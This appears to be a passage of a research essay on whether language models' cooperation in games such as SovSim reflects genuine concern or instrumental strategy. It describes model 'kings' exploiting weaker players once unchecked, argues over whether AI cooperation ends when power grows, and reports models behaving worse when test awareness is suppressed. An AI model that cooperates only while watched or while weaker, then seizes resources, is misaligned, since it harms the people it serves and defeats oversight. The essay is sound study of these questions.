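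A selfish player could produce both results if it overestimated the chance of future rounds in the tournament and ignored the later months as king. The agent's written reasons give this some support, since they were about fostering trust in the tournament and about the current month's payoff as king. Habit could also explain both results, because tit-for-tat specifies a first move in the prisoner's dilemma but not how much a king should take when any amount is allowed.

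Payne and Alloui-Cros report that GPT-4o-mini cooperated on 95.7% of its 194 moves in this tournament, so it must have defected about eight times. Only five of those defections were retaliation, which doesn't quite fit their description of the model as a nearly pure cooperator that never started a defection. The few other defections hardly change the overall pattern, but they are another reason not to read the cooperation as an absolute commitment.

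SovSim allows a cleaner comparison, because the payoff formula stays the same when the distribution of power changes. Borah found that GPT-4o-mini, playing among equals, never took more than its equal share of a sustainable harvest, even in month twelve, when each player could take $30 and had no future harvest to protect. Taking $15 less than the limit costs a player $1.25 and gives the other three $11.25 in total. If the model understood this, its restraint among equals implies that it gave the others' payoffs at least 1/9 the weight of its own, while its conduct as king implies at most 1/9.

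So a stable weight isn't an obvious fit even within this one experiment. A player with a weight above 1/9 should also have taken nothing in month twelve, but the GPT-4o-mini players with equal power took almost $13 each on average over the year. Taking roughly equal shares looks more like following a rule of fairness, and a king whose prompt grants it a right to everything would get little guidance from that rule.

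These results don't rule out every form of concern. People who care about others also treat them differently depending on the relationship, their roles and what the others have done. But if the weight given to others can change freely with each game, it no longer predicts anything. A useful account of GPT-4o-mini's concern would have to specify in advance which features of a new game should raise or lower that weight.

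### Would the concern survive a large difference in power?

Researchers disagree about what cooperation between today's models implies for AI systems far more powerful than people. One side expects instrumental cooperation to end once it no longer serves the AI's goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, makes a version of this argument in *Niceness Is Unnatural* (2022). He argues that people came to value kindness for its own sake through a particular evolutionary history, and that an AI could develop useful cooperation without valuing kindness in this way.

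On this view, a system that can calculate when kindness benefits it doesn't need to care about being kind. It would trade with people and keep its promises while they had something to offer or could retaliate. A caring system would behave the same way during that period, so a long record of cooperation among equals would do little to distinguish the two.

GPT-4o's kings fit this prediction, since they held back for eleven months and took nearly everything in the twelfth. The kings who emptied the pool in the first month are weaker evidence for it, because they would still have gained from cooperating.

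The opposing view is that training can produce concern that doesn't depend on payoff, even if it rewards only behavior. Evolution is this side's main example too. Natural selection favored parents whose children survived, yet parents don't love their children as a means of spreading genes. Batson suggests that empathy for strangers extends this parental instinct.

In one of Batson's experiments, people read about Kayla, who was in need, and rated their concern for her from 1 to 7. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) reports an average rating of 4.25 when Kayla was a student, 5.42 when she was a child, 5.22 when she was a dog and 4.84 when she was a puppy. The subjects felt more concern for a child or a dog than for the student, who was most like them. If Batson is right, a motive that arose because it helped people's own children now extends to animals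 that carry none of their genes.

Developers can also train for concern more directly than evolution selected for it. They can reward a model for everyone's payoff, as Tennant and colleagues did, or train it on examples in which an agent gives something up for a partner who can't repay it. Both methods can reinforce kindness even when it doesn't raise the agent's own payoff.

Soares's side can reply that rewarding considerate behavior doesn't determine which motive produces it. A model could learn to value others' welfare, to follow a rule that applies in familiar games, or to please whoever is grading it. All three motives would earn the same reward during training but might lead to different behavior once the model had much more power. GPT-4o-mini's equal shares disappeared when it became king, which is a small example of a rule that didn't carry over.

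Researchers also disagree about how much concern would be enough to protect people. The less a powerful system has to give up to leave people unharmed, the less it would need to value their welfare to do so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has made a similar argument in discussions with Soares. If a system controlled vast resources, even slight concern for people might lead it to set aside the little they need.

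But this argument requires the concern to be about what people themselves want. A system might instead care about something that only resembled human welfare in training, such as expressions of satisfaction, and could produce these in ways people would hate. The concern would also have to survive further training. In CoopShift, training for other purposes changed how much one model cooperated.

The games played so far can't settle the question for either side. A model would give the strongest evidence of concern that doesn't depend on payoff if it understood its advantage, had no instruction to be selfish or kind, and still sacrificed its own payoff for weaker partners in many unfamiliar settings. Even that model might act differently if it had real power.

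### What evidence from inside a model could add

Researchers can examine a language model in ways that Batson couldn't examine his students. They can record its activations, the numbers the network computes while it reads a prompt, and train a simple classifier called a probe to detect what information they contain. They can then alter those activations and see whether the model's choice changes.

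Such tests could rule out some of the rival explanations. If probes found no sign that a model had registered that a round was the last, its cooperation in that round would look like an oversight. If the model had registered both that the round was the last and that it would gain from defecting, ignorance would be a much less likely reason for its cooperation.

Test awareness can be checked in a similar way. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reports that the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations after internal representations linked to recognising tests were suppressed. Suppressing these representations during a king game could show whether a king's generosity depends on believing that someone is watching.

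Evidence of concern would be stronger if changing the model's representation of its partner's payoff changed its choice when the partner can't respond, and had the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma, a fishery and a negotiation. Finding the representation alone wouldn't be enough, because a selfish player also has to track its partner's gains and losses to predict retaliation.

Researchers could test Sober and Wilson's distinction by suppressing the activations that represent the model's own expected future payoff. Instrumental cooperation should then fall, while terminal concern should still influence the model's choice. The two may be hard to separate in practice, because the same activations can carry several kinds of information, and suppressing them may impair the model's reasoning in general.

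Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are public. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B would be good candidates, because both sustained the pool when the agents had equal power, but it collapsed in every run with a king.
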